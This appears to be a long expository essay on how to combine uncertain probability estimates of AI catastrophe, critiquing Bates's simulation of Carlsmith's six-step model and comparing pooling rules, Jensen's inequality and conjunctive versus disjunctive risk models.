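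Both runs produced a skewed distribution and a geometric mean of odds higher than 1.6%. But only about 35–40% of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, compared with about half in the main run. Bates treats these checks as support for the argument, but they support only the claim that the distribution is skewed. For the world to be more likely than not to be low-risk, more than 50% of the simulated worlds would need a risk below 3%.

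Another run used the unadjusted estimates of Carlsmith and his reviewers. Low-risk worlds were again much more common than high-risk ones, so the skew isn't unique to the new survey.

As a negative check, where the effect should disappear, Bates varied each of Carlsmith's original probabilities 20 times by no more than 1%. The simulation gave almost exactly Carlsmith's answer. This is useful evidence that the spreadsheet works and that wide results come from wide inputs. It can't show whether it is reasonable to sample the steps' probabilities independently, because inputs that barely vary give almost the same product whether or not they are correlated.

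Some of Carlsmith's steps may overlap too much to be sampled separately, so in the last check Bates merged steps until four were left. The most extreme low results disappeared and very low-risk worlds became somewhat less common, but the geometric mean of odds hardly moved, because one very low answer among four steps is still enough to make the product small.

### Mixing one person's answers with another's

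After the Future Fund's competition shut down, Open Philanthropy announced a smaller successor, partly to encourage people to publish work they had already started. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, said that work posted after 23 September 2022 would be eligible, which let Bates enter the essay. A year later, Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported that the essay had won one of two $25,000 third prizes, from 135 submissions.

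Schukraft wrote that the judges did not agree with every argument in the winning entries and sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected, so the prize was not an endorsement of the 1.6%. Schukraft also said that the winners had not changed the judges' views a great deal as a group.

Several readers thought the essay's main fault was drawing the estimate for each step from a different person. In a comment under Schukraft's announcement, Jaime Sevilla, who generally favours the geometric mean of odds, called the assumption of independence the core problem. Sevilla would have calculated each respondent's overall probability first and then averaged those.

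Bates had already conceded in the essay that the method is "incredibly brittle" when parameters are correlated. If the first AGI is a copy of a human brain, for example, its arrival date and the difficulty of aligning it may be linked, so a simulation can't draw them independently. After a reader raised this problem, Bates published a table of correlations between the survey answers. The answers were more correlated than chance would produce, but most of the correlation involved the alignment step. Bates argued from the shortened model that one or two correlated steps would not change the overall pattern.

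Another reader suggested a more direct test, which was to multiply each respondent's own six answers together and compare the results with the simulation.

| Method | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each step from a randomly chosen person | 1.6% | 9.65% |
| All six steps from the same person | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Skipped questions make the comparison slightly inexact, but they can't explain a gap this large. Bates estimated that the mixing might be lowering the result by about half, and didn't think this invalidated the analysis when the uncertainty covers an order of magnitude. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that the results are skewed, but a weaker one of the claim that the Future Fund's estimate was too high, because the arithmetic mean of 17.3% is above the fund's 15%.

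Some of the gap arises because the very low answers were concentrated among a few respondents, and mixing spreads them across more combinations. In reply to another critic, Bates reported that five respondents gave exactly one probability below 10%, two gave two, two gave three and one gave four, for a total of 19 low answers from 10 people. If those 19 had fallen at random among the 42 respondents, the expected number with three or more would be about 0.3, but there were three. Only 24% of respondents gave any step a probability below 10%, but at least 37% of the mixed combinations should include such an answer, and each of those combinations must have a total below 10%.

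The survey can't show whether these respondents know something relevant to several steps or just tend to give low estimates, so the arithmetic mean could reasonably be 10% or 17%.

### How much depends on a few answers

A reader also asked what would happen without the most extreme answers, since a few careless respondents could strongly influence a geometric mean. The forecasting group Samotsvety had done something similar for nuclear risk, dropping the highest and lowest of seven forecasts before averaging. Bates removed the top and bottom 10% of answers to each step, about four at each end, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

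Low-risk worlds were still more common than high-risk ones, but many of the lowest results were gone. Bates called this an important limitation that the essay had overlooked. After the trimming, only the step about containing AGI still had answers that differed by an order of magnitude, so the mechanism behind the original result barely applied.

Bates was unsure whether the trimming was justified, and compared the problem to a cancer drug trial, which can find that a drug works 50% better than its rivals without ruling out that it is no better. Bates thought it would be radical to claim that people know nearly every step towards an AI catastrophe more precisely than that. The comparison supports keeping wide ranges in general, but it doesn't show that the people who gave the four lowest answers to each question had good reasons for them.

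The 1.6% is also far below what respondents said they believed. One reader cited a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger of people working on long-term AI risk, in which the lowest of the 44 respondents' figures was 1.9%. Bates agreed that almost everyone in the new survey had also put the overall risk above 1.6%, but replied that the Fermi paradox had been similar, since nearly everyone who worked on the Drake equation expected many civilisations until Sandberg and colleagues included the uncertainty. This defence works only if including uncertainty has the same effect in both problems.

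### Billions of chances or one

In another comment under Schukraft's announcement, Ted Sanders explained why it might not. The expected number of civilisations and the probability of having none are different quantities, and both can be high at once. A probability of catastrophe, by contrast, is already the quantity the forecaster wants. After rereading the essay, Sanders became more sympathetic to it and came to see the assumption of independence as the greater error. His original distinction is still correct, and a short derivation shows why.

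Let *p* be the probability that a civilisation arises around one star, and let *M* be the number of stars. If *p* is known and the stars are independent of one another, the probability that the galaxy is empty is

(1 − *p*)ᴹ.

If *p* is uncertain, the forecaster has to average this expression over the possible values of *p*. With E for the arithmetic mean over those values, the probability of an empty galaxy is

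E[(1 − *p*)ᴹ].

A forecaster who puts in a single best guess calculates (1 − E[*p*])ᴹ instead. For any *M* above 1, the graph of (1 − *p*)ᴹ against *p* is convex, which means that it falls steeply at first and then flattens out. A straight line between two points on such a curve lies above the curve, so the average of the heights at a low *p* and a high *p* is greater than the height at the *p* halfway between them. Jensen's inequality is the general form of this rule, and here it says that

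E[(1 − *p*)ᴹ] ≥ (1 − E[*p*])ᴹ.

When *M* is 1, the graph is a straight line and the two sides are equal. The event happens with probability E[*p*] and doesn't happen with probability 1 − E[*p*], regardless of the spread of *p*.

Two cases show the effect of *M*. In the first, *p* is certain to be 10%. In the second, *p* is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, which also averages 10%.

| Number of chances | Probability of no event if *p* is 10% | Probability of no event if *p* is 1% or 19% |
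|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 51.3% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 18.3% |

With a hundred chances, the uncertainty makes an empty result almost 7,000 times as likely. A galaxy has 100 billion chances, so Sandberg and colleagues could raise the probability of an empty galaxy from 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to more than 20% without changing the average number of civilisations.

The model in Bates's essay treats permanent loss of control over AGI as something that either happens once or doesn't happen. The probability that it happens is E[*p*], which the simulation puts at 9.65%. This mean already includes the low-risk worlds, so their share is no reason to lower it. One reader noticed that the dangerous worlds alone rule out 1.6% as the probability of a catastrophe. If 7.6% of worlds have a risk above 35%, they contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the mean.

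An illustration that Bates borrows from the blogger Scott Alexander hides this difference. In it, God flips a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The mean is 5 billion, but finding none should surprise nobody, since that happens half the time. A critic of the essay changed the example so that the coin sets the risk of extinction at either 3% or 33%. The probability of extinction is then 18%, the mean of the two risks, and that is the right number to use.

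Bates says the method suits problems where the model multiplies conditional probabilities, the uncertainty about them is very wide, and one outcome is enormously different from all the others. AI risk arguably has all these features. But Bates leaves out the large number of chances, without which the uncertainty couldn't have changed the probability of an empty galaxy.

The argument would partly hold if many AI systems each had a separate chance of causing a catastrophe, with the same unknown probability. In the table's example with ten chances, uncertainty lowers the probability of at least one catastrophe from 65.1% to 48.7%. Both figures are still far above the 10% for a single system, so this result would offer little reassurance. It would also need a different model, because Bates's model assumes that only one AGI is ever invented. Bates names this assumption as a limitation and later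 wrote a second essay on the model's structure.

Having one chance also makes it harder to define a low-risk world. Another reader described a lottery with a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball. One could describe the risk as equally likely to be 9.9% or 10.1%, as equally likely to be 1% or 19%, or as having a 90% chance of being 0.1% and a 10% chance of being 99.1%. The share of worlds with a risk below 3% is then 0%, 50% or 90%, respectively, but the overall chance of drawing a dangerous ball is 10% in every case.

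These descriptions would have different consequences for stars, because a galaxy in which life is almost impossible would look quite different from one in which it is merely uncommon. A single catastrophe doesn't provide the repeated outcomes needed to tell the descriptions apart. Dividing worlds into low-risk and high-risk is therefore useful only if the division reflects a fact that people could discover beforehand, such as how hard it is to contain a misaligned system. Bates built the worlds from differences between survey answers, but a respondent who wrote 50% might have meant that the outcome is a matter of luck, or that it depends on a fact about AI that nobody has established yet.

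## Whether wide uncertainty lowers or raises the risk

Bates saw wide uncertainty as grounds for optimism because most of the simulated worlds were fairly safe, but it can just as easily seem alarming because nobody can rule out the dangerous ones. Either way, the forecaster has to turn many possible probabilities of catastrophe into one judgement of the risk.

### From many probabilities to one

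For a single event, the law of total probability says how to do this. Suppose the possible worlds have weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, which add up to 1, and the event has probability *p*₁ in the first world, *p*₂ in the second and so on. Then

P(event) = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

The right-hand side is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

A reader of Bates's essay illustrated the rule with a game. A fair coin toss decides whether the player gets a coin that lands heads 2% of the time or one that lands heads 98% of the time. The player wins if that coin and a separate fair coin both land heads. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which average to an overall chance of 25%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds would instead give a probability of 9.0%.

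Suppose a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. With a 25% chance of winning, the player gains $5 a round on average, and with a 9.0% chance the player loses $11. Someone who plays many rounds, with a new toss each time to choose the coin, will win about a quarter of them and come out ahead. A player who relied on the 9.0% from the geometric mean of odds would turn down a good bet.

As in the lottery with the dangerous ball, the mean doesn't depend on how the forecaster divides up the worlds. In the most detailed description of the game, each world includes how every coin lands, so the chance of winning is 0% in three quarters of the worlds and 100% in the rest. The mean is still 25%, but the median falls to 0% and the geometric mean of odds becomes undefined.

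Dangerous worlds set a minimum for the overall (mean) risk, as the riskiest 7.6% of Bates's worlds did. If worlds with a risk of at least *t* have a total weight of *w*, the overall risk is at least *w* × *t*. This rule can be used to check whether other people's beliefs are consistent. For example, someone who puts the overall risk at 1% can't consistently give more than 2% of the weight to worlds where the chance of catastrophe is at least 50%.

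The distribution still matters after the forecaster has calculated its mean, because it determines how the probability should change with new evidence. In *[Draft] The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, the forum writer titotal (2024) gives the example of a coin that could have any bias, with every bias equally likely at first. After three heads in a row, the probability of another head is 80%. If the next toss is tails, the probability drops to 67%. If the coin were already known to land heads 80% of the time, the probability would stay at 80% after the tails.

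### Aida and Bjorn

It is less clear how to combine forecasts from different people. Possible worlds exclude one another, but two forecasters can both be partly right, and each may know something the other doesn't.

The earlier example of two people who rate all six steps at 10% and 99% comes from another of Bates's readers, who called them Aida and Bjorn. Aida's overall probability is one in a million and Bjorn's is about 94%. The arithmetic mean of the two is 47%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 0.4%.

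The 47% is correct if exactly one of Aida and Bjorn is right and each is equally likely to be. An assessor who believes this can also reach 47% by estimating one step at a time. The assessor gives the first step 54.5%, the average of Aida's 10% and Bjorn's 99%. If that step happens, Bjorn becomes more credible because he thought it almost certain and Aida thought it unlikely. His weight rises from 50% to 91%, which is 0.99/(0.99 + 0.10), so the assessor gives the second step 90.8%. The remaining steps get 98.1%, 98.9%, 99.0% and 99.0%, and the product of all six is 47%.

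If the assessor kept trusting them equally at every step, the product would be only 2.6%, the same as when a simulation mixes their answers. The reader thought this unrealistic because people who disagree so consistently probably have different overall views of AI, so the assessor should trust Bjorn less on the other steps if he was wrong about the first.

Another reason the geometric mean of odds gives a low answer is that it is very sensitive to how small Aida's total is. If her total were 1% instead of one in a million, the geometric mean of odds would rise from 0.4% to 28.7%, while the arithmetic mean would rise only from 47.1% to 47.6%.

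Bates preferred the 0.4% because the arithmetic mean treats Aida's estimate as if it were roughly 1%. This is a fault only if Aida has evidence that the risk is as low as one in a million, and all she gave was six estimates of 10%.

### The case for averaging odds

Jaime Sevilla argued in 2021 that forecasters should normally combine different people's probabilities with the geometric mean of odds. In one of his examples, an outsider gives an event a 10% probability, and an insider with private information gives it either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The arithmetic mean is about 5% in both cases, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%, so it reflects the insider's knowledge.

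He also points out that the arithmetic mean can give one person with a high estimate too much influence. If nine experts say 0.1% and a tenth says 90%, the arithmetic mean is 9.1% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.25%. The floor argument applies here only if the tenth expert has a one-in-ten chance of being right.

Sevilla's main theoretical argument concerns new evidence. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%, and both then see evidence they consider four times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, each should multiply their odds by four. An assessor could combine the forecasts before or after this revision.

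| Method | Combine first, then revise | Revise first, then combine |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Arithmetic mean with equal weights | 63.2% | 55.4% |

Statisticians call the property in the first row external Bayesianity. A group that uses the geometric mean of odds responds to evidence as a single consistent person would.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the opposite rule. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, and the assessor has no idea which to trust, the paper recommends the average probability, 5.5%, over the 3.2% that comes from averaging the log odds. Its author told Sevilla that external Bayesianity is a flaw, because new evidence should also change how much the assessor trusts each expert.

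In the example above, suppose the evidence had an 80% chance of appearing if the event was coming and a 20% chance if it wasn't. The forecaster who said 50% would have given the evidence a 50% chance of appearing, and the one who said 10% would have given it a 26% chance. If the assessor weights the forecasters in proportion to those two chances after the evidence appears, the arithmetic mean is 63.2% whether the forecasts are averaged before or after updating. The arithmetic mean fails the test only when the assessor ignores what the evidence shows about the forecasters.

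Eric Neyman, who co-wrote a paper on pooling, connected each average to a way of scoring forecasts. The arithmetic mean goes with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Someone who picks one of the two forecasts, 10% or 50%, at random can expect a score of 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. Forecasting the arithmetic mean, 30%, lowers both scores by 0.04, and no other forecast guarantees a bigger improvement.

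The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It treats 1% and 0.01% as very different forecasts, whereas the Brier score treats them as almost the same. Under the logarithmic score, the geometric mean of odds, 25%, gives the best guaranteed improvement. Neyman concluded that people who care about the difference between small probabilities have reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds.

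### How the averages perform in tests

Sevilla's strongest evidence was a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues of 1,300 forecasters and 69 questions about geopolitics. The geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. An "extremised" version did better still. It multiplies the average logarithm of the odds by a number above 1, which pushes the forecast towards 0% or 100%. An older experiment by David Seaver, with groups of four people answering trivia questions, found little difference between the two means. However, most individual answers in that experiment were between 5% and 95%, where the choice of mean matters less.

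One of Sevilla's readers, who posts as Simon M, then compared the methods on 847 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

| Average | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier score, all forecasts weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.138 |

The geometric mean of odds does best in both columns, but the weighting makes a bigger difference than the choice of mean. Even the arithmetic mean of recent forecasts beats the geometric mean of odds across all forecasts.

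Part of this advantage may come from forecasters being too cautious. Averaging odds tends to give more extreme results than averaging probabilities, which helps if the individual forecasts are too close to 50%. Simon M noted that Metaculus forecasts were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards. Sevilla tested this by moving both averages away from 50%, each by the amount that gave it the best score. Their Brier scores were then identical, and the geometric mean of odds did better only on the logarithmic score. Because he chose the amounts after seeing the outcomes, this is weak evidence about future questions.

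Recent tests on AI forecasters have found smaller differences between averaging methods. *AIA Forecaster (2025)* tested a system that made ten forecasts for each of 1,610 questions. A single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182, compared with 0.1140 for the arithmetic mean of the ten and 0.1138 for the median, so averaging helped but the type of average hardly mattered. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs (2026)* found that averaging the logarithms of the odds did not consistently do better than averaging the probabilities. Both studies combined repeated forecasts from the same system, though, and these provide less independent information than forecasts from different human experts would.

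These tests support the geometric mean of odds as a reasonable default for ordinary forecasting questions, but they provide little evidence about how well it works when one forecaster gives an extremely small probability, as Aida does. Simon M's calculation covered only probabilities between 1% and 99%, so it included no forecasts as low as one in a million. Checking forecasts that small would take an enormous number of questions with known outcomes, and AI catastrophe has no past outcomes to check against.

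If one forecaster says 0% and nobody says 100%, the geometric mean of odds is 0% however many others disagree. *Two Heads Are Better Than One (2026)*, which compares ways of combining language models' forecasts, adopts this as a convention for every rule it tests. Sevilla would assume that anyone who says 0% isn't taking the question seriously, and would pull the most extreme answers inwards before averaging. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms (2026)* describes a similar trade-off between the geometric approach, which emphasises what forecasters agree on, and the arithmetic approach, which preserves their disagreement.

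### Ord's objections and Sevilla's exception

Toby Ord objected to using the geometric mean of odds to combine probabilities for every purpose. His first example is a choice between a certain gain of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 or nothing. One expert gives the gamble a 10% chance of success and another gives it 0.1%. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities makes the gamble worth about 25, more than the certain gain, but the geometric mean of odds makes it worth only about 5.

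If the second expert says one in a billion instead, the arithmetic mean still makes the gamble worth 25. Under the geometric mean of odds, the gamble is no longer worth taking, even if the prize rises to 500,000. Ord thought it absurd to refuse the gamble when one of the two experts still gives it a 10% chance.

His second example seems to count against the arithmetic mean. One expert puts the chance that an institution fails in any given year at 10%, and another puts it at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, which implies an expected lifespan of about 20 years. But if the first expert is right, the institution will last 10 years on average, and if the second is right, it will last 1,000, so the expected lifespan is 505 years.

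These figures are compatible because the 5% applies only to the first year. Each year the institution survives is evidence for the second expert, so the annual risk should fall over time. As with the empty galaxy, the spread changes the answer because the event has many chances to happen.

In Ord's third example, no kind of average gives the right answer. Someone deals a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and whoever holds the king wins. The first two players each look at their own card and privately report a 50% chance that the third player will win. Any average of their reports is 50%, but the third player is certain to win, because either of the first two would have reported 0% if they held the king.

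The right combined forecast in the card game depends on how the forecasters' information fits together. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation (2026)* describes a simpler case, in which each expert has separate evidence that is independent once the true outcome is fixed. Bayes' rule then adds the effects of the evidence on the log odds rather than averaging them. If two experts both started at 50% and separate evidence moved each of them to 10%, their combined odds are 1/9 × 1/9, which is a probability of 1.2%. If they both started at 10% and learned nothing, the combined probability is 10%. An assessor who sees only the two final forecasts can't tell these cases apart.

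*Every pooling rule has its world (2026)* identifies situations where the geometric mean of odds is exactly right. In one, both forecasters repeat the same evidence, so adding its effect on each forecast would count it twice.

After these discussions, Sevilla kept the geometric mean of odds as his default but recommended the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. For example, a forecaster might make one estimate assuming that advanced AI will come from today's methods and another assuming that it will come from copying human brains. The forecaster should then average the two estimates, weighting each by the probability of its assumption, as the law of total probability requires.

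In Bates's survey, each respondent's total is one person's forecast, so Sevilla's default applies and gives 2.3%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 17.3%. But Bates's argument uses the simulated results, each of which combines several people's answers and so isn't any one person's forecast. Bates describes these results as worlds we might live in, which would make them mutually exclusive. In that case even Sevilla's rules call for the arithmetic mean, which gives a 9.65% probability of catastrophe. The 1.6% figure therefore has little support as a probability, although a forecaster who trusts Sevilla's default could still defend an answer of around 2% from the same survey.

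### The humble cosmologist

The arithmetic mean can also produce alarming numbers from almost no information. In titotal's story, a journalist asks a cosmologist for the probability that the universe is a computer simulation and will be shut down. The cosmologist says he has no idea, but the journalist insists on numbers, so the cosmologist gives a 1% chance that the probability is between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, a 1% chance that it is between 10⁻⁹⁹ and 10⁻⁹⁸, and so on up to a 1% chance that it is between 10% and 100%. The newspaper's headline later says he predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown.

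The journalist has done the sum correctly. Let *a* be the lowest probability the cosmologist considers. His beliefs are log-uniform, which means that the logarithm of the probability *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between ln *a* and 0. That range has length ln(1/*a*), so the density of *p* itself is 1/(*p* ln(1/*a*)). To get the mean, multiply the density by *p* and integrate from *a* to 1. The two *p*s cancel, leaving a constant over a range of length 1 − *a*:

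mean = (1 − *a*)/ln(1/*a*).

With *a* at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, ln(1/*a*) is about 230, so the mean is 1 in 230. The median is 10⁻⁵⁰.

About 90% of the mean comes from the top slice, where the risk is between 10% and 100%, and another 9% comes from the slice below it. The other 98 slices together contribute about 1%. Changing the upper limit affects the mean very differently from changing the lower limit.

| Range of possible probabilities | Median | Mean |
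|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 23 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 1 in 230 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 | 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ | 1 in 2,303 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.01 | 10⁻⁵¹ | about 1 in 22,600 |

A cosmologist who considers a wider range of tiny probabilities ends up with a lower mean, so the story doesn't show that more uncertainty always means more risk. The lower limit is also arbitrary because, as Vasco Grilo noted in a comment on the post, this kind of risk has no natural minimum. He added that the mean approaches zero as that limit does. In the last row of the table, removing the top two slices cuts the mean almost a hundredfold.

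To show what is wrong with the 1 in 230 estimate, titotal imagines a device that would permanently protect the universe from shutdown but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying it. If the cosmologist goes by the mean, he should switch it on, because that would cut the risk from 1 in 230 to 1 in 1,000. But he has no evidence that anyone is running a simulation, and titotal would refuse to switch it on. More generally, titotal worries that using the mean gives more weight to dangers nobody can disprove. The chance that an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs will hit Earth this century is only about 1 in a million, but people know that because they have evidence about asteroids.

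Will Howard replied that the problem is the cosmologist's prior, the beliefs he held before seeing any evidence. Spreading those beliefs evenly over orders of magnitude is a specific assumption, even though it looks humble, and the answer depends heavily on the lower limit. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice meant to assume as little as possible, would put the mean at 50%, which is no better because most strange claims about the universe are false. Howard thought the real difficulty was turning a clever argument for the simulation idea into a probability.

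The device makes it easier to see why this is a good reply. Suppose the cosmologist lowers the top slice from 1% to 0.1% and moves the rest of its weight to the bottom of the range. The mean falls to about 1 in 1,200, and the device becomes the greater danger. His choice therefore depends on whether the chance that shutdown is a serious threat is 1% or 0.1%, and he never considered that question. He filled in the top slice only to complete the pattern. Another commenter, harfe, sided with the journalist's calculation and suspected that the cosmologist had stated a much higher risk than he believed.

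Evidence would also affect the top slices first. Suppose his numbers described the annual risk of shutdown. The universe has lasted 13.8 billion years, which would be extremely unlikely if that risk were near 10%. Updating on that survival lowers the mean to about 1 in 3 trillion a year. Survival may be weaker evidence than this suggests, because nobody could observe a universe that had already been shut down.

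Owen Cotton-Barratt thought the headline was misleading for a different reason. It makes 1 in 230 sound like an established fact, when the cosmologist had said there was a 1% chance that we live in a world where the danger is high. The cosmologist's wording gives readers a reason to check whether the 1% is justified, which may lead to different choices.

The same problem can arise with AI. In another of titotal's examples, Harriet gives a 5% chance to a view in which AI almost certainly kills everyone, a 70% chance to one in which the risk is 1%, and a 25% chance to one in which the risk is about one in a trillion. Her overall risk is 5.7%, and 5 percentage points of that come from the first view. The 5.7% is a sensible estimate if she chose the 5% after weighing the arguments for that view, but it is poorly supported if she chose the 5% because it felt impolite to say less. A critic of high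 AI risk estimates would do better to dispute the weight on the dangerous view than to point out that most of the weight is on the other views.

### What the uncertainty is spread around

Wider uncertainty can raise the probability of a single event, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on what stays fixed as the spread grows. If the mean stays fixed, so does the probability, because the two are equal by definition. If the median stays fixed, the mean, and therefore the probability, can rise or fall.

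| Three equally likely probabilities | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 1% | 3.7% |
| 0.02%, 1%, 50% | 1% | 17.0% |
| 10%, 50%, 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 50%, 99%, 99.98% | 99% | 83.0% |

A risk of around 1% has far more room to rise than to fall, so uncertainty by a large factor in either direction raises the mean. Near 99%, wide uncertainty lowers it. Many people put the risk of AI catastrophe at the low end, so if their estimates are medians, wide uncertainty is a reason for more concern.

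Before adjusting an estimate for uncertainty, a forecaster therefore has to know whether it is a median or a mean. Carlsmith's total was 5.1%, and his model gave about 1% with low-end inputs and about 40% with high-end ones. Suppose 5.1% is his median, and each of those extremes deserves a tenth of the weight. The mean would then be 8.2%. But Carlsmith gave each step a probability that was meant to express his overall confidence in it. If each probability also allows for what he would have learned from the earlier steps, as the assessor's did in going from 54.5% to 90.8%, then their product is already a mean, and the width of the range is no reason to move the 5.1% up or down.

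## How the structure of a risk model changes the answer

In the made-up six-step model, catastrophe requires six events. Suppose instead that survival requires six safeguards, such as a working method for aligning AI and an agreement not to deploy AI without it. Each safeguard independently has a 0.3 or 0.9 probability of holding. The same arithmetic now gives the probability of survival, which averages 4.7%, so catastrophe averages 95.3%.

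The second model is disjunctive, because the failure of any one safeguard is enough for catastrophe. Widening the uncertainty moves its median risk in the opposite direction from the first model's.

| Two possible values for each input | Median risk if catastrophe needs all six steps | Median risk if survival needs all six safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 only | 4.7% | 95.3% |
| 0.5 or 0.7 | 4.3% | 95.7% |
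| 0.4 or 0.8 | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| 0.3 or 0.9 | 2.0% | 98.0% |

The mean risk is 4.7% in every row of the first model and 95.3% in every row of the second. Bates used a distribution like the one in the first model's bottom row to conclude that the world is probably safe. The same reasoning about safeguards would imply that the world is probably doomed, since 66% of the combinations give a risk above 97%.

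*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article from the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, uses Carlsmith's numbers to show that as uncertainty about each step grows, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75% while the mean barely moves. The article points out that the median would rise instead in a model where survival depends on solving six technical problems.

Links between inputs raised the mean risk in the six-step model, but they lower it here. When all six inputs are high or low together, survival rises to 26.6%, so the risk falls to 73.4%. This is because linked safeguards tend to fail together, and once one failure has made catastrophe certain, a second does no extra harm.

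Rewording a model does not have these effects. Carlsmith also wrote his six steps in positive form, where humanity is safe if dangerous systems stay infeasible (35%) or, failing that, if people lack strong incentives to build them (20%), and so on for the other four steps. This gives a 95% chance of safety, which matches the original 5% risk because catastrophe still requires every step.

### Soares's case that catastrophe is the default

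In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that survival is what requires many things to go right. In his example, humanity reaches 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the alignment problem is fairly easy (75%) and AI researchers address the problem seriously and competently (60%). The product is 22.5%, which leaves a 77.5% risk. These were not his own estimates, but an illustration of how moderate doubts about each condition lead to a high risk when survival requires all of the conditions.

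In 2022 Soares published a longer list of conditions for avoiding ruin. There has to be a workable way to use advanced AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Researchers have to foresee every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. The first organisation to build advanced AI has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, without leaking the technology. He put the probability of ruin within the lifetimes of people alive today above 90%.

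Soares accepted that the items on his list are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances. He also accepted that some items can substitute for others, so a very good technical solution might make international coordination less important.

Substitutes matter because a product gives only the probability that all the conditions hold. If the conditions together guarantee survival, the full formula is

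P(survival) = P(all hold) + P(at least one fails) × P(survival if at least one fails).

Carlsmith replied to Soares that humanity might survive even if one of the three conditions fails, for example if it has less than 20 years to prepare. If it had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, its total chance would be 22.5% + 77.5% × 30%, or 45.8%, about double the 22.5% from multiplying the three conditions together. Carlsmith's own six-step model similarly leaves out the chance of catastrophe by other paths, but he doubted that those paths made up as much as half of the risk. If he is right, including them would keep his 5.1% estimate below 10.2%.

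The choice of structure depends partly on what the modeller expects to happen if nobody intervenes. In Soares's view, the danger continues until somebody ends it, because many organisations are working towards advanced AI and any one of them could cause a catastrophe. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* also gives the opposing view that humanity survived earlier threats without a clear path to permanent safety. A list of conditions for success can leave out the possibility that humanity survives without meeting them all.

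The deadline also affects the answer. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which assesses Carlsmith's report, favors asking whether humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A world that reaches 2070 unharmed but with the problem unsolved would fail that test, though Carlsmith's model counts it as a success.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares also suspected that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from the number of steps. People who want to sound reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near 50%, so whatever the subject, the product of *n* steps is about 1 in 2ⁿ, or 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six.

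Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example in *The multiple stage fallacy* comes from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50% probability and put Trump's overall chance at 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. At 50% each, the remaining two implied a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

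Yudkowsky thought the main mistake was failing to update. A forecaster who estimates stage five has to imagine having already watched Trump win the first four, and people rarely revise their beliefs as much in imagination as they would in reality. He also warned that forecasters overlook other routes to the same outcome. Because they prefer middling probabilities, they can then make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

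The gap between 25% and 74% is good evidence that Silver's probabilities for the later stages were too low, but Yudkowsky chose the example after the forecast had started to fail. He also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out alternative routes because they were much less likely. He wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy.

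Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so if an estimate is too low, either its inputs are too low or the model leaves out some paths to the outcome. In a small test, Soares answered two versions of Carlsmith's argument. For a three-step version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that the six-step version would come out lower, and his answers of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% multiply to 69%. Doubling the number of steps lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, even though he was on guard against the bias.

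Carlsmith got about 5% from both versions. He cautioned that he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his answers consistent, so this is weak evidence that the bias didn't affect him. His better defence is that some outcomes require many things to happen, such as someone winning the lottery and soon afterwards being struck by lightning during a shark attack. Reducing such an argument to one or two steps hides how much has to happen.

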